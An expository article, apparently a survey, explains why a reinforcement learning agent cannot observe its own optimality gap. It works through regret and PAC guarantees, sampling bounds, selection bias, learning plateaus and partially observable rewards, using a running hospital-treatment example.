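# The hidden optimality gap: why a reinforcement learning agent cannot see how good its current policy is

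## The learner, its policies and the optimality gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. The program takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The method is used in programs that play chess better than any human and in controllers for simulated robots, and researchers have proposed it for choosing medical treatments.

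The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. Both the reward and the new state depend partly on chance. In a clinic, the state might be the patient's condition, the action a dose, and the reward a score for recovery. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. This expectation averages over chance events whose probabilities the agent usually does not know, so it has to learn.

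Many tasks are divided into separate runs, called episodes. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, and then the task restarts. The agent can revise its policy after every episode, so learning produces a sequence of policies, where $\pi_k$ is the policy used in episode $k$.

An agent that always took the action with the best record so far could miss a better one that it had hardly tried. It therefore has to explore by taking actions whose value is still uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes a simple method in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. According to *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of diagnostic experiments, exploring poorly understood actions can improve later performance, but using existing knowledge may give better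 results in the short run. Exploring in a simulator mostly uses computer time, but exploring in a clinic can harm patients, so random trials of dangerous treatments are unacceptable.

### Value, sampled return and gap

The value of a policy, $V^{\pi}$, is the expected total reward of an episode played with that policy: the average over endlessly many episodes with the policy held fixed. The sampled return is the total reward that one episode actually yields, and it varies by chance. The optimal value, $V^{\star}$, is the highest value that any policy can reach in the task. The optimality gap in episode $k$ is the difference

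$$\Delta_k = V^{\star} - V^{\pi_k}.$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines the gap this way for tasks in which each reward lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed $H$. The paper calls a policy's value its "return", a word that other papers use for the total reward from a single episode. The two quantities need separate names because they behave very differently.

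Suppose a hospital lets a learning program choose treatments. Each patient is one episode, which ends in success (reward 1) or failure (reward 0), so a policy's value is its success rate. The hospital's current practice succeeds in 70% of cases. The program's present policy succeeds in 60%, and the best possible policy would succeed in 80%. The true optimality gap is the difference between the best possible policy and the program's present one, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or on average twenty fewer successes per hundred patients. The sum of the gaps over all episodes so far is the regret, the usual measure of reward lost during learning.

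The hospital knows the 70% from its records. The learner receives only a 1 or a 0 from each patient. It doesn't know the 60% or the 80%, and the gap is the difference between those two numbers.

A program may see a patient's age and history before treatment begins. This information is the context of the episode. The best achievable success rate and the gap both vary from patient to patient, so a policy with an average gap of 0.20 might be nearly optimal for common cases and very poor for rare ones.

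Whether the gap matters during learning depends on who bears the consequences of a poor policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes two settings. In the more common one, the agent has a training phase, usually followed by a test, and only the final policy counts. In the other, there is no separate training phase, and the agent must perform well from the start. The hospital is in the second setting because it treats patients with every intermediate policy.

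### One bad action and a bad policy

The word "gap" has a second use in this literature, for a single action in a single state. Write $V^{\star}(s)$ for the best expected reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^{\star}(s,a)$ for the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ there and acts optimally ever after. The action's gap is $V^{\star}(s) - Q^{\star}(s,a)$, the price of one mistake followed by perfect play. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, connect it to the gap of a whole policy by an exact identity: a policy's gap equals the expected sum of the action gaps it meets in an episode,

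$$V^{\star} - V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(V^{\star}(S_h) - Q^{\star}(S_h, A_h)\big)\right].$$

Their illustration is a self-driving car. Running a red light at a crowded junction has a very large action gap. Once the car is in the junction, steering slightly left or right barely changes the severity of the crash, so those actions have small gaps. Their toy version has two decisions. In a numerical example, the right first action earns 0.51, and the wrong one leads to a second decision, where the better choice earns 0.01 and the worse choice earns 0. The first mistake has an action gap of 0.50 and the second a gap of 0.01, so a policy that makes both has a gap of 0.51, as the identity requires. An agent that has learned to avoid the first mistake doesn't need to learn about the second. For the same reason, a policy can have a gap of zero and still choose bad actions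 in states it never reaches.

The identity also implies that we cannot tell from a policy's gap alone where the policy goes wrong. The hospital's gap of 0.20 could come from a choice that lowers every patient's chance of success by 0.20, or from one that lowers it by 0.40 for half of them.

### The best policy and the best one within reach

$V^{\star}$ is the best that any policy could achieve, but no agent searches through all policies. An agent represents its policy in a particular form, often a neural network with certain inputs, and that form may exclude the best policy. Suppose the hospital's program doesn't receive the result of one blood test that matters, and the best policy without it succeeds in 75% of cases. Then the program cannot close 0.05 of the 0.20 gap by learning. The other 0.15 is the difference between its current policy and the best one it could represent.

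In real tasks, this split is usually impossible to compute. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, built a control problem small enough to solve with formulas. A controller observes one moving quantity and pushes on it at regular intervals. A second quantity, which the controller never observes, also drives the first. The score penalizes both deviation from zero and effort, so lower is better. The controller's policy has one adjustable number, the gain, which sets how hard it pushes back against what it observes. The policy-class gap is how much worse the best policy of this form scores than the ideal controller. The learning gap is how much worse the policy that learning settles on scores than that best policy.

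| Policy | Gain | Cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal controller | – | 0.1989 | – |
| Best policy of the permitted form | 1.649 | 0.2196 | 10.4% above the ideal (policy-class gap) |
| Resting point of learning | 24.79 | 0.2964 | 35% above the best of the permitted form (learning gap) |

Nearly four fifths of the total excess cost therefore comes from learning. The learner is an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates how good each situation is and the actor uses those estimates to adjust the policy. The unseen quantity keeps disturbing the visible one, on average adding as much motion as the control removes. Because the critic has no term for an unseen cause, it can fit this persistent fluctuation only by making its estimate of cost rise much too steeply with distance from zero. At the best permitted policy, it overestimates that curvature fifteenfold (16.7 against a true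 1.11), and the actor responds by making the control stronger and stronger.

Almost all of the learning gap disappears with a longer lookahead, which means that the learner counts more of the observed costs before relying on the critic's estimate. At the longest setting Gözel tabulates short of the limit, the resting point has a cost of 0.2198. Memory did not help when Gözel trained neural networks for ten million steps, some on only the latest observation and others on the last 32, which hold enough information to estimate the unseen quantity. With a short lookahead, the median costs were 0.3175 and 0.3165 respectively, and no run of either kind had a cost below 0.2196.

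These proportions come from one small model and may not carry over to others. The formulas describe the average update, and Gözel does not prove that actual runs converge to the resting point. An earlier implementation with shorter training did show a benefit from memory. Still, the model is enough to show that an agent whose average update has fallen to zero need not be close to the best policy it could represent.

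### Why more data can bring a worse policy

The gap usually does not shrink steadily as episodes accumulate. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, more data typically means better performance. Dann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning typically lacks this property because the agent has to explore, and that sharp drops in performance are common, for instance when the agent enters a part of the state space it has not tried before.

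In the hospital example, sensible behaviour can make performance drop. Suppose the program has settled on a treatment that succeeds in 70% of cases, which leaves a gap of 0.10. Another treatment has hardly been tried. It might be the 80% treatment, and the program can find out only by using it. If its true success rate is 40%, the gap rises to 0.40 for as long as the trial lasts, so patients do worse even though the program is gathering more data.

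The optimality gap can also widen when the distribution of contexts changes, even if the agent tries nothing new. Dann and colleagues changed this distribution halfway through a simulation of four million episodes, and the gap spiked because what the agent had learned was suited to the old distribution.

Exploration is only one cause, and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) reviews several others. The agent generates its own training data, so each change of policy also changes the data for the next update. Many methods update estimates from other estimates (bootstrapping), so errors can compound. When a neural network replaces a table with one entry per state, an update meant for some states can worsen the agent's behaviour in others.

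The same team measured how far performance slips. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update, and repeated each task with 30 random seeds. To approximate each policy's value they ran it from 500 starting states, far more evaluation than ordinary training includes. Their measure of degradation is

$$\delta = \frac{\text{best value so far} - \text{current value}}{\text{best value so far} - \min(\text{current value},\ \text{average value so far})}.$$

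Degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best yet, and 1 when the policy has fallen to the running average or below. If the hospital's program had peaked at 75%, averaged 50% and now stood at 60%, its degradation would be 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Median degradation in the experiments ranged from 0.02, for landing a simple two-dimensional spacecraft, to 0.44, for a two-legged walker. Degradation tended to be higher in tasks with more complicated physics, and highest early in training.

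These figures cover one algorithm, and the experiment does not measure how much each cause contributed to the drops. They also measure distance from the best policy *so far*. An agent whose policies had all been poor could show no degradation and still have a large optimality gap.

### The formulation of 2019

Regret analyses had summed optimality gaps for years before anyone built a framework around the fact that the gaps are hidden during learning. *Policy Certificates*, by Christoph Dann, Lihong Li, Wei Wei and Emma Brunskill, was the first to do so. It was posted in November 2018 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Dann and colleagues write that the gaps $\Delta_k$ are hidden while the algorithm runs, and that the algorithm observes only a sum of rewards, which is a sample from a distribution whose mean is the policy's value. As a result, nobody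 knows whether the algorithm "is playing a good or potentially bad policy". A hidden gap can still be bounded, and they propose issuing such a bound, called a certificate, before each episode.

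## Why the learner cannot read off its own gap

Dann and colleagues spend one sentence on the claim that the gap is hidden. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The gap is the difference between two numbers, the optimal value and the value of the policy in use.
2. The learner gets only noisy samples of its policy's value, often one per policy, because the policy then changes.
3. The optimal value depends on policies that the learner has not played.
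4. So nothing that the learner observes is a sample of the gap.

Calculating the gap requires both the current policy's value and the best policy's value. Belomestny, Levin and colleagues (2021) point out in *UVIP* that even precise knowledge of a policy's value gives no reliable information about its distance from the best policy. A hospital that knew its program succeeds with 60% of patients would still not know whether the best possible rate is 61% or 95%. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in deployed systems, gives the same reason for calling the true regret unobservable in practice. It adds that this makes it hard to benchmark algorithms by regret or check them against their theoretical regret bounds.

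### How many episodes one policy takes

Start with the easier number, the value of the current policy. Suppose the hospital's program keeps its policy fixed while staff count successes among $n$ patients. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean. With $\hat V_n$ for the observed success rate and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerated error,

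$$P\big(|\hat V_n - V^{\pi}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To know the success rate within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the hospital needs the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 738.$$

So it takes 738 patients, all treated under one policy, to estimate a success rate as "60%, give or take five points". The number of patients grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of one point takes 18,445. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for every distribution of results in the range. For the five-point margin, the usual normal approximation gives about 370 patients when the success rate is near 60%. If an episode's total reward can lie anywhere between 0 and $H$, the Hoeffding figure for the same absolute error grows by a factor of $H^2$.

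A program that revises its policy after every patient gets only one result for each policy, not 738. For $n = 1$, the same formula gives a margin of 1.36, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1.

Averaging over recent patients doesn't solve this, because the average of the last 738 results estimates the average value of all the policies used in that time, not the value of the latest one. Suppose the program used a treatment that succeeds with 70% of patients until 50 patients ago, when exploration led it to switch to one that succeeds with 40%. The expected average over the window is still 68%, which hides most of the drop.

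Differences between patients increase the number of patients needed again. If one patient in a hundred has a rare condition, the hospital must treat about 73,800 patients under an unchanged policy before it has 738 with that condition. Gazi and colleagues describe a similar shortage of data in phone apps that send people health prompts. Each person supplies few interactions and may delete the app if the prompts become a burden. Designers can pool data across users to reduce the noise, but this shifts the policy towards what suits the average user.

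### Why the best-looking policy looks too good

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the policy was fixed before the data were collected. But a learner uses a policy because past data favoured it, so reusing those data to judge the policy gives an estimate that is biased upward.

Suppose the program has tried 20 policies on 50 patients each, and every policy has a true success rate of 70%. The observed rates scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and the program picks the policy with the highest. That highest rate averages about 82%, although the chosen policy is no better than the other 19, and it is at least 80% about four times in five. Since the best possible policy also succeeds 80% of the time, even a hospital that knew the optimal value would usually conclude that the gap had closed when it was really 0.10.

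New data remove the bias. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested agents that steer simulated robots through mazes. They ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random mazes and picked out the mazes where it did worst. Some of these were picked only because the agent had been unlucky, so the team ran the agent on them again and reported the new success rate.

The other remedy is to keep the old data and use a wider margin. If each of the 20 policies is allotted a twentieth of the permitted 5% error probability, then with 95% confidence all 20 estimates, including the winner's, are within the margin of their true values.

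| Margin of error | Episodes for one policy fixed in advance | Episodes for each of 20 policies, if the best-looking one is then chosen |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 185 | 335 |
| ±0.05 | 738 | 1,337 |
| ±0.02 | 4,612 | 8,356 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 | 33,424 |

This correction requires listing the candidates before collecting the data. A reinforcement learning algorithm builds its policy from the data, so the candidates are all the policies it might have built. If each policy fixes one action for each state at each step, then even with only two actions, ten states and ten steps there are $2^{100}$ candidates, too many to test individually.

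Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's value from data collected with others, so it doesn't need separate trials. But Dann and colleagues note that existing methods assume a fixed policy and offer little or no guarantee when an algorithm computed the policy from the same batch of data. These methods also don't estimate the value of the unknown best policy.

### Two worlds with the same data

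The learner faces a deeper obstacle than noise, which an example without noise can show. Suppose an episode consists of ten choices between two options, with a reward only at the end. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of choices, and a policy is one of them. In world A, one randomly chosen sequence gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. In world B, every sequence gives 0. Nothing else is random, so a single episode is enough to measure a policy's value exactly.

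The learner now tries 500 different sequences, and all of them give a reward of 0. This outcome is certain in world B and has probability 524/1,024, or about 0.51, in world A, where it requires the rewarded sequence to be among the 524 still untried. The learner's records are then identical in the two worlds, but the policy it has just played has a gap of 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

An average, a trend line or a neural network's estimate computed from that record is the same in both worlds, so it must misstate the gap in at least one of them. Random guessing doesn't solve this problem. If the learner answers "world A" with probability $q$ after 500 failures, it errs with probability $q$ in world B and with probability $0.51(1-q)$ in world A, and no choice of $q$ brings both below about 0.34.

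The learner can still make a reasonable estimate of its gap. If it starts with even odds on the two worlds, Bayes' rule puts the probability of world A at 0.34 after 500 failures, so its expected gap is 0.34. But the actual gap is either 0 or 1, and the estimate depends as much on the starting odds as on the 500 episodes. If the learner had started with odds of nine to one for world A, the same episodes would have led to an estimate of 0.82.

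The example works because the learner cannot infer one sequence's reward from another's. Suppose instead that each choice adds its own fixed amount to the reward, whatever the other nine are, and that the learner knows this. It then needs only eleven episodes: one with any starting sequence, and ten that each change a single choice from that sequence. From these it can work out the better option at every point and add up the amounts to get the optimal value, even if it has never played the optimal sequence. The third step of the argument therefore needs more than the fact that the best policy is unplayed. That policy's value is unknowable when nothing the learner knows connects the unplayed policies with the ones it has played.

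### Known maximum rewards

Rewards usually have a ceiling, but it gives the learner only an upper bound on its gap. No treatment succeeds with more than 100% of patients, so a policy with a 60% success rate has a gap of at most 0.40. The true gap in the hospital example is 0.20, and the learner can't use the ceiling to distinguish that from 0.40 or from zero. In the ten-choice example, the ceiling implies only that the gap is at most 1, which is true in both worlds.

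The bound becomes useful as the policy's return approaches the ceiling. A program that succeeds with 97% of patients has a gap of at most 0.03, whatever the best policy is. In world A, a learner that happens to find the rewarded sequence can infer that its gap is zero, because no return can exceed 1.

If the ceiling is also known to be attainable, the argument fails. The optimal value is then a known constant, and subtracting one episode's sampled return from it gives a sample of the gap. Rutherford and colleagues used this in a comparison method called *Perfect Regret*. On mazes known to be solvable, the best success rate is 1, so one minus the agent's success rate comes close to its regret. The learner still has to run enough episodes to estimate its success rate, but that is an ordinary sampling problem. Training on the mazes with the highest scores worked well. When the team applied the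 same formula to unrestricted random mazes, results were poor, because an impossible maze has a success rate of zero and gets the maximum score even though no agent could do better.

We rarely know the best achievable performance in real tasks. For a hospital, curing every patient is an upper limit, but no policy will reach it.

### Known models and simulators

A learner that knows the probabilities governing the task can compute the gap without observing it. In a task with a fixed number of steps, it finds the best action in every state for the last step, then for the step before, and so on back to the start, which gives the optimal value. Repeating the backward pass with the current policy's actions gives that policy's value, and the gap is the difference between the two.

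In tasks without a fixed end, where rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the corresponding method is value iteration. The learner starts with an estimate for each state that cannot be too low, such as the discounted total from earning the maximum reward at every step. It repeatedly replaces each estimate with the highest sum any action gives of immediate reward and discounted estimates for the states that may follow. As Belomestny and colleagues explain, the estimates never fall below the optimal value, and each round shrinks the largest possible error by the factor $\gamma$. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates start at 10 and are at most about 0.05 too high after 50 rounds.

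This objection succeeds only if the model is correct and the computation is feasible. Chess meets the first condition, since the rules are a perfect model, but nobody has computed the value of perfect play from the opening position. In a clinic, the program lacks a correct model. It can use estimated probabilities instead of the true ones, but Belomestny and colleagues note that the results may then fall below the optimal value, so they no longer give a guaranteed upper bound on the gap. For example, if a good outcome happens not to occur in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the computed optimum is too low.

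A simulator gives less information than a written-out model, because it only produces random outcomes, but it can be enough to bound the optimal value from above. The procedure that Belomestny and colleagues propose does this with a simulator that can be started in any state with any action. A hospital cannot put a living patient in a chosen condition to see what a chosen dose does. Gazi and colleagues contrast a racing game, in which an agent could practise extensively before it beat champion players, with systems that interact with people, for which simulators of that quality are generally lacking. If the simulator is poor, the bound applies to the gap in the simulator and may not hold for the real system.

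### Exhaustive search

The learner can determine which world it is in by trying all 1,024 sequences. It may have to try every one, because after 1,023 failures the last sequence could still be the rewarded one. A learner that accepts a 5% chance of missing the rewarded sequence can stop after 973. So in a small task with no randomness, the learner can determine its own gap by exhaustive search, but only after trying nearly every bad policy.

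The number of sequences doubles with each further choice, and with thirty choices it exceeds a billion. Randomness adds to the trials needed for each sequence. If the good sequence yields a reward only half the time, one failure no longer rules it out, and the learner needs five failures in a row to reduce the chance of wrongly ruling it out to 3%. Dann and colleagues reject this approach because estimating the optimal value by evaluating every policy would mean evaluating exponentially many.

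When the same states recur, the learner can save effort by testing actions in states instead of testing whole policies. Practical methods for bounding the optimal value work this way.

### A flat learning curve

A learning curve can level off while there is still much to gain, though people who train these systems often take a flat curve as a sign that little remains. In the ten-choice example, the curve is flat at zero for 500 episodes in both worlds, and in world A the gap is as large as it can be. That task was built to be awkward, but the problem is more general.

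Many algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise its value fastest. Learning stalls when the gradient is close to zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains that this can happen either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it rarely visits the states with better rewards. A policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad it is. For a chain of states with the reward at the far end, the paper proves that the gradient can be exponentially small in the length of the task, and so can many of the higher derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. Examining those derivatives therefore doesn't help the learner tell whether its policy is nearly optimal.

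The same paper shows that a small gradient does imply a small gap if training episodes begin in a wide enough spread of states to cover those that an optimal policy would visit. The chain fails this condition because every episode begins in the same state. A simulator can often be started in any state, but a hospital cannot choose the states in which its patients arrive. The implication can also fail if the agent's estimate of the gradient is biased, as in Gözel's control problem, where learning settled well short of the best permitted policy.

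*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives practical examples from language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In these runs, the models hardly ever succeeded for a long stretch, then improved abruptly and converged quickly. The pattern appeared in models from two families, and on tasks as different as program synthesis and writing code to simulate bouncing balls. In one run, continued training after the abrupt improvement led to a collapse.

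*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives such plateaus mathematically for a simplified model in which problems come in levels of increasing length. When each level is much harder than the one before, the policy earns almost no reward on the next level for a long time, then masters it quickly. During the plateau, the few rewards on long problems come mostly from lucky guesses and give no useful direction. Practice on shorter problems keeps improving the policy's internal features, even after the rewards for those problems have stopped rising. This brings the policy closer to mastering the longer problems, but its reward on them hardly changes.

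A plateau above zero can mislead as well. In *BroRL* (2025), a language model had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. When training continued with the same method, its performance stagnated and then declined over nearly 134 hours. A second continuation from the same point sampled 512 attempts at each problem, and after 98 hours it outperformed the first on mathematics, coding and logic-style puzzles. The plateau was a limit of the training method, not of the task. Nobody could have known this from the flat curve alone, or can tell from the new scores how far the better policy is from the best one.

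### Other learners as a yardstick

A learner that doesn't know the optimal value might use another learner's performance instead. Researchers in unsupervised environment design have tried this and several other substitutes. Their methods generate training levels for an agent and pick those where its regret is largest, so they must estimate that gap for every level. *TRACED* (2025) notes that existing methods rely on substitutes because the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments.

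The PAIRED method estimates the gap by training a second agent and taking the difference between the two agents' results. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that on a hard but solvable level, both agents fail at first, so the estimated gap is zero even though the true gap is large. Another method trains a separate agent on each level until it stops improving. This takes a great deal of computation, and the estimate is still only as good as the policy the training finds.

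An approximation that is easier to compute takes the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level and subtracts the agent's own prediction of its value, so both terms of the gap are guesses. Rutherford and colleagues tested this measure and another common one on 2,500 robot mazes, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. They conclude that such measures correlate with the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so much of the training time goes to mazes the agent has already mastered. They suggest that this happens because the agent, which sees only a small part of the maze, predicts its own value badly.

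Comparing a learner with others works better for the more modest aim of choosing among them. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, study a program that chooses in each round which of several learning algorithms to follow. One of their methods estimates an algorithm's average gap as the highest average reward in the pool minus the algorithm's own, with an allowance for noise. If two algorithms average 0.60 and 0.65, the estimated gap of the first is 0.05, even if a policy with a value of 0.80 exists. This is enough for choosing between the two, because their shared distance from the optimum cancels out in the comparison. The accompanying theorem bounds the program's regret against the true optimum, but the bound depends on an unobserved quantity, the regret of the best algorithm in the pool.

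An earlier version of the idea, in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020), needs an upper bound on the best algorithm's regret as an input. The paper proves that no method can achieve near-optimal regret without this bound. Pacchiano and colleagues do not need it, but their guarantee contains the square of the best algorithm's regret coefficient (its regret divided by the square root of the number of rounds), so the guarantee weakens quickly if even the best algorithm learns slowly.

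### Unobserved but not always unboundable

Comparing a policy with others gives a minimum for its gap, because the optimal value is at least as high as the value of any policy tried so far. The hospital's current practice succeeds with 70% of patients, so a program that succeeds with 60% has a gap of at least 0.10. The ceiling on rewards gives a maximum for the gap.

With 738 patients treated under one fixed policy and an observed success rate of 60%, the true rate lies between 55% and 65% with 95% confidence. The best policy's rate is at least 0.70 and at most 1, so the gap is between 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 and 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. However many more patients the hospital treats under the same policy, this range can narrow only to between 0.10 and 0.40. To raise the lower limit further, the hospital would have to find a better policy. To reduce the upper limit further, it would have to use a better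 policy or have some reason to believe that no untried policy is much better than the known ones. Any such reason involves an assumption about how the task is built, for example that the same states recur with the same probabilities. Policy certificates rest on assumptions of this kind.

In most tasks the gap is hidden in the sense that the learner never receives a measurement of it. The learner can still put an upper bound on the gap unless the size of the possible rewards is also unknown. Suppose the rewarded sequence in world A gives a reward of unknown size instead of 1. After 500 failures the learner's gap might be zero or a million, and the learner cannot infer a limit from its records.

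### When the agent does not see the reward

So far, the learner has received the reward of each episode it played. In some tasks, even that can be missing. A patient may recover at home and never report back, or a sensor may fail. The outcome is just as good or bad as if it had been recorded, but the learner doesn't receive the reward.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, study such tasks as monitored Markov decision processes. These add a monitor between the agent and the environment, which at each step either shows the agent the true reward or shows nothing. The agent's actions can affect what the monitor shows, sometimes in exchange for a penalty. The agent must still maximize all rewards, including those it doesn't see.

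Their example is a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, because the coin's reward counts even if the agent doesn't see it.

An optimistic agent, which assumes the best about whatever it hasn't yet measured, never learns this. It expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it goes for the nearer one. Seeing the small reward would normally correct its expectation, but the reward is hidden, so the agent keeps taking the small coin. It also has no reason to push the button, because it knows that pushing carries a penalty and believes it is already getting the best reward. Its gap stays the same however long it runs, and nothing it observes indicates a problem.

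Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from the estimates of reward. Their agent occasionally seeks out the combination of state and action it has tried least, including those that involve the button, regardless of the reward it expects. They prove that the agent eventually learns the optimal policy, as long as every reward can be observed under some circumstances.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops that condition. In its example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can go left any number of times but never finds out what it received. Suppose the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.6 and the treasure 1. An agent that always goes up then has a gap of 0 if the snake is on the left, and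 0.4 if the treasure is. In the ten-choice example, 1,024 episodes were certain to reveal the gap, but no number of episodes can reveal it here, because the two possibilities produce the same observations under every policy.

Kazemipour and colleagues therefore change the goal. They look for the policy that does best in the worst of all the worlds the agent could never tell apart, which means treating every permanently invisible reward as the lowest possible. In the example, the agent goes up. To avoid giving up too early on rewards that are merely hard to observe, their algorithm alternates between assuming the worst about rewards it has never seen and deliberately trying to see them. They prove a limit on how long it takes to get close to the cautious optimum. In the example, the cautious policy may have a permanent gap of 0.4, but an agent that knows the range of possible rewards can know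 that the gap is no larger.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls tasks in which no reward is ever visible "hopeless". More commonly, only some rewards are visible, and even the policy's own value can stay uncertain. Suppose 30% of the hospital's patients never report back, and 60% of the others recover. Known recoveries are then 42% of all patients. The policy's success rate is 42% if none of the missing patients recovered and 72% if all of them did. Data from more patients would make both figures more precise, but the 30-point difference would remain.

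## What regret and sample-complexity guarantees say about a single episode

Researchers can often prove bounds on a learning algorithm's optimality gaps before it has seen any data. These bounds hold for every task in a class, such as all tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Most of them limit the sum of the gaps $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \ldots$ across episodes, or the number of gaps that exceed a threshold, but a patient treated in one episode is affected only by that episode's gap.

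### Regret bounds

The regret after $T$ episodes is $R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Delta_k$. A high-probability regret bound is a function $F$ with

$$P\big(R(T) > F(T,\delta)\big) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user accepts, for example 5%. In the uniform version, the bound holds for every $T$ at once. An expected-regret bound instead limits the average of $R(T)$ over all the ways the run could turn out by chance. In the hardest tasks, even the best algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gap per episode still shrinks towards zero.

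Suppose an algorithm has a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes, in a task where an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. Every episode may have had a gap of 0.01, or 100 episodes may have had a gap of 1 and the other 9,900 no gap. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make the same point with a medical example in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, noting that regret does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

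The figure does limit how many bad episodes there were. With a regret of 100, at most 200 episodes can have had a gap above 0.5. An episode picked at random from the 10,000 has an expected gap of 0.01. But the patient who arrives next is number 10,001, not a random one. Since gaps are never negative, the most that a uniform regret bound implies about that patient is

$$\Delta_{T+1} \le R(T+1) \le F(T+1,\delta).$$

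If $F$ is about 100 at this point, the inequality is useless, because no gap can exceed 1. It also gets weaker with time, because $F$ grows. Dann and colleagues conclude in *Policy Certificates* that a regret bound gives only a trivial guarantee for an individual gap, because it doesn't show which gaps are small.

### Two kinds of PAC guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". One kind of PAC guarantee counts mistakes. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes, over an endless run, whose gap exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is

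$$P\big(N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta,$$

where $F$ is a polynomial that also depends on $S$, $A$ and $H$. Suppose the hospital knows that at most 500 patients will ever meet a gap above 0.10. After 10,000 patients, it still can't tell whether those 500 episodes are over, because it never sees which episodes counted as mistakes.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines the other kind of guarantee as one under which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm outputs a policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after a specified number of episodes. For tasks with finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$, and $H$ steps per episode, the best possible number of episodes grows as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is two million episodes,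 ignoring constants and logarithms.

A user who keeps the delivered policy fixed has a guarantee for each later episode, as long as the mix of cases stays the same. The guarantee doesn't cover the two million episodes before delivery. Its 5% failure probability applies to whole training runs, not to separate patients. If the guarantee fails for a run, the hospital may treat every later patient with a poor policy.

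Both kinds of PAC guarantee fix the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, and neither requires the algorithm to improve once its gap is within that tolerance. As Dann and colleagues point out, an algorithm can satisfy a PAC bound even if its gap exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they find a policy within the tolerance.

### Uniform-PAC

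The 2017 paper proposed a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC, in which one bound covers every tolerance at the same time:

$$P\big(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, only finitely many episodes then have a gap above 0.1, only finitely many above 0.01, and so on, so the gap converges to zero. An ordinary PAC guarantee follows for every tolerance.

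A regret bound follows too. Each gap equals the length of the interval of tolerances that it exceeds, so adding up the gaps of the first $T$ episodes is the same as adding up the mistake counts over all tolerances:

$$R(T) \le \int_0^H \min\{T, N_\varepsilon\}\, d\varepsilon.$$

If $N_\varepsilon$ is at most $C/\varepsilon^2$, the integral is at most $2\sqrt{CT}$, which has the best possible dependence on $T$.

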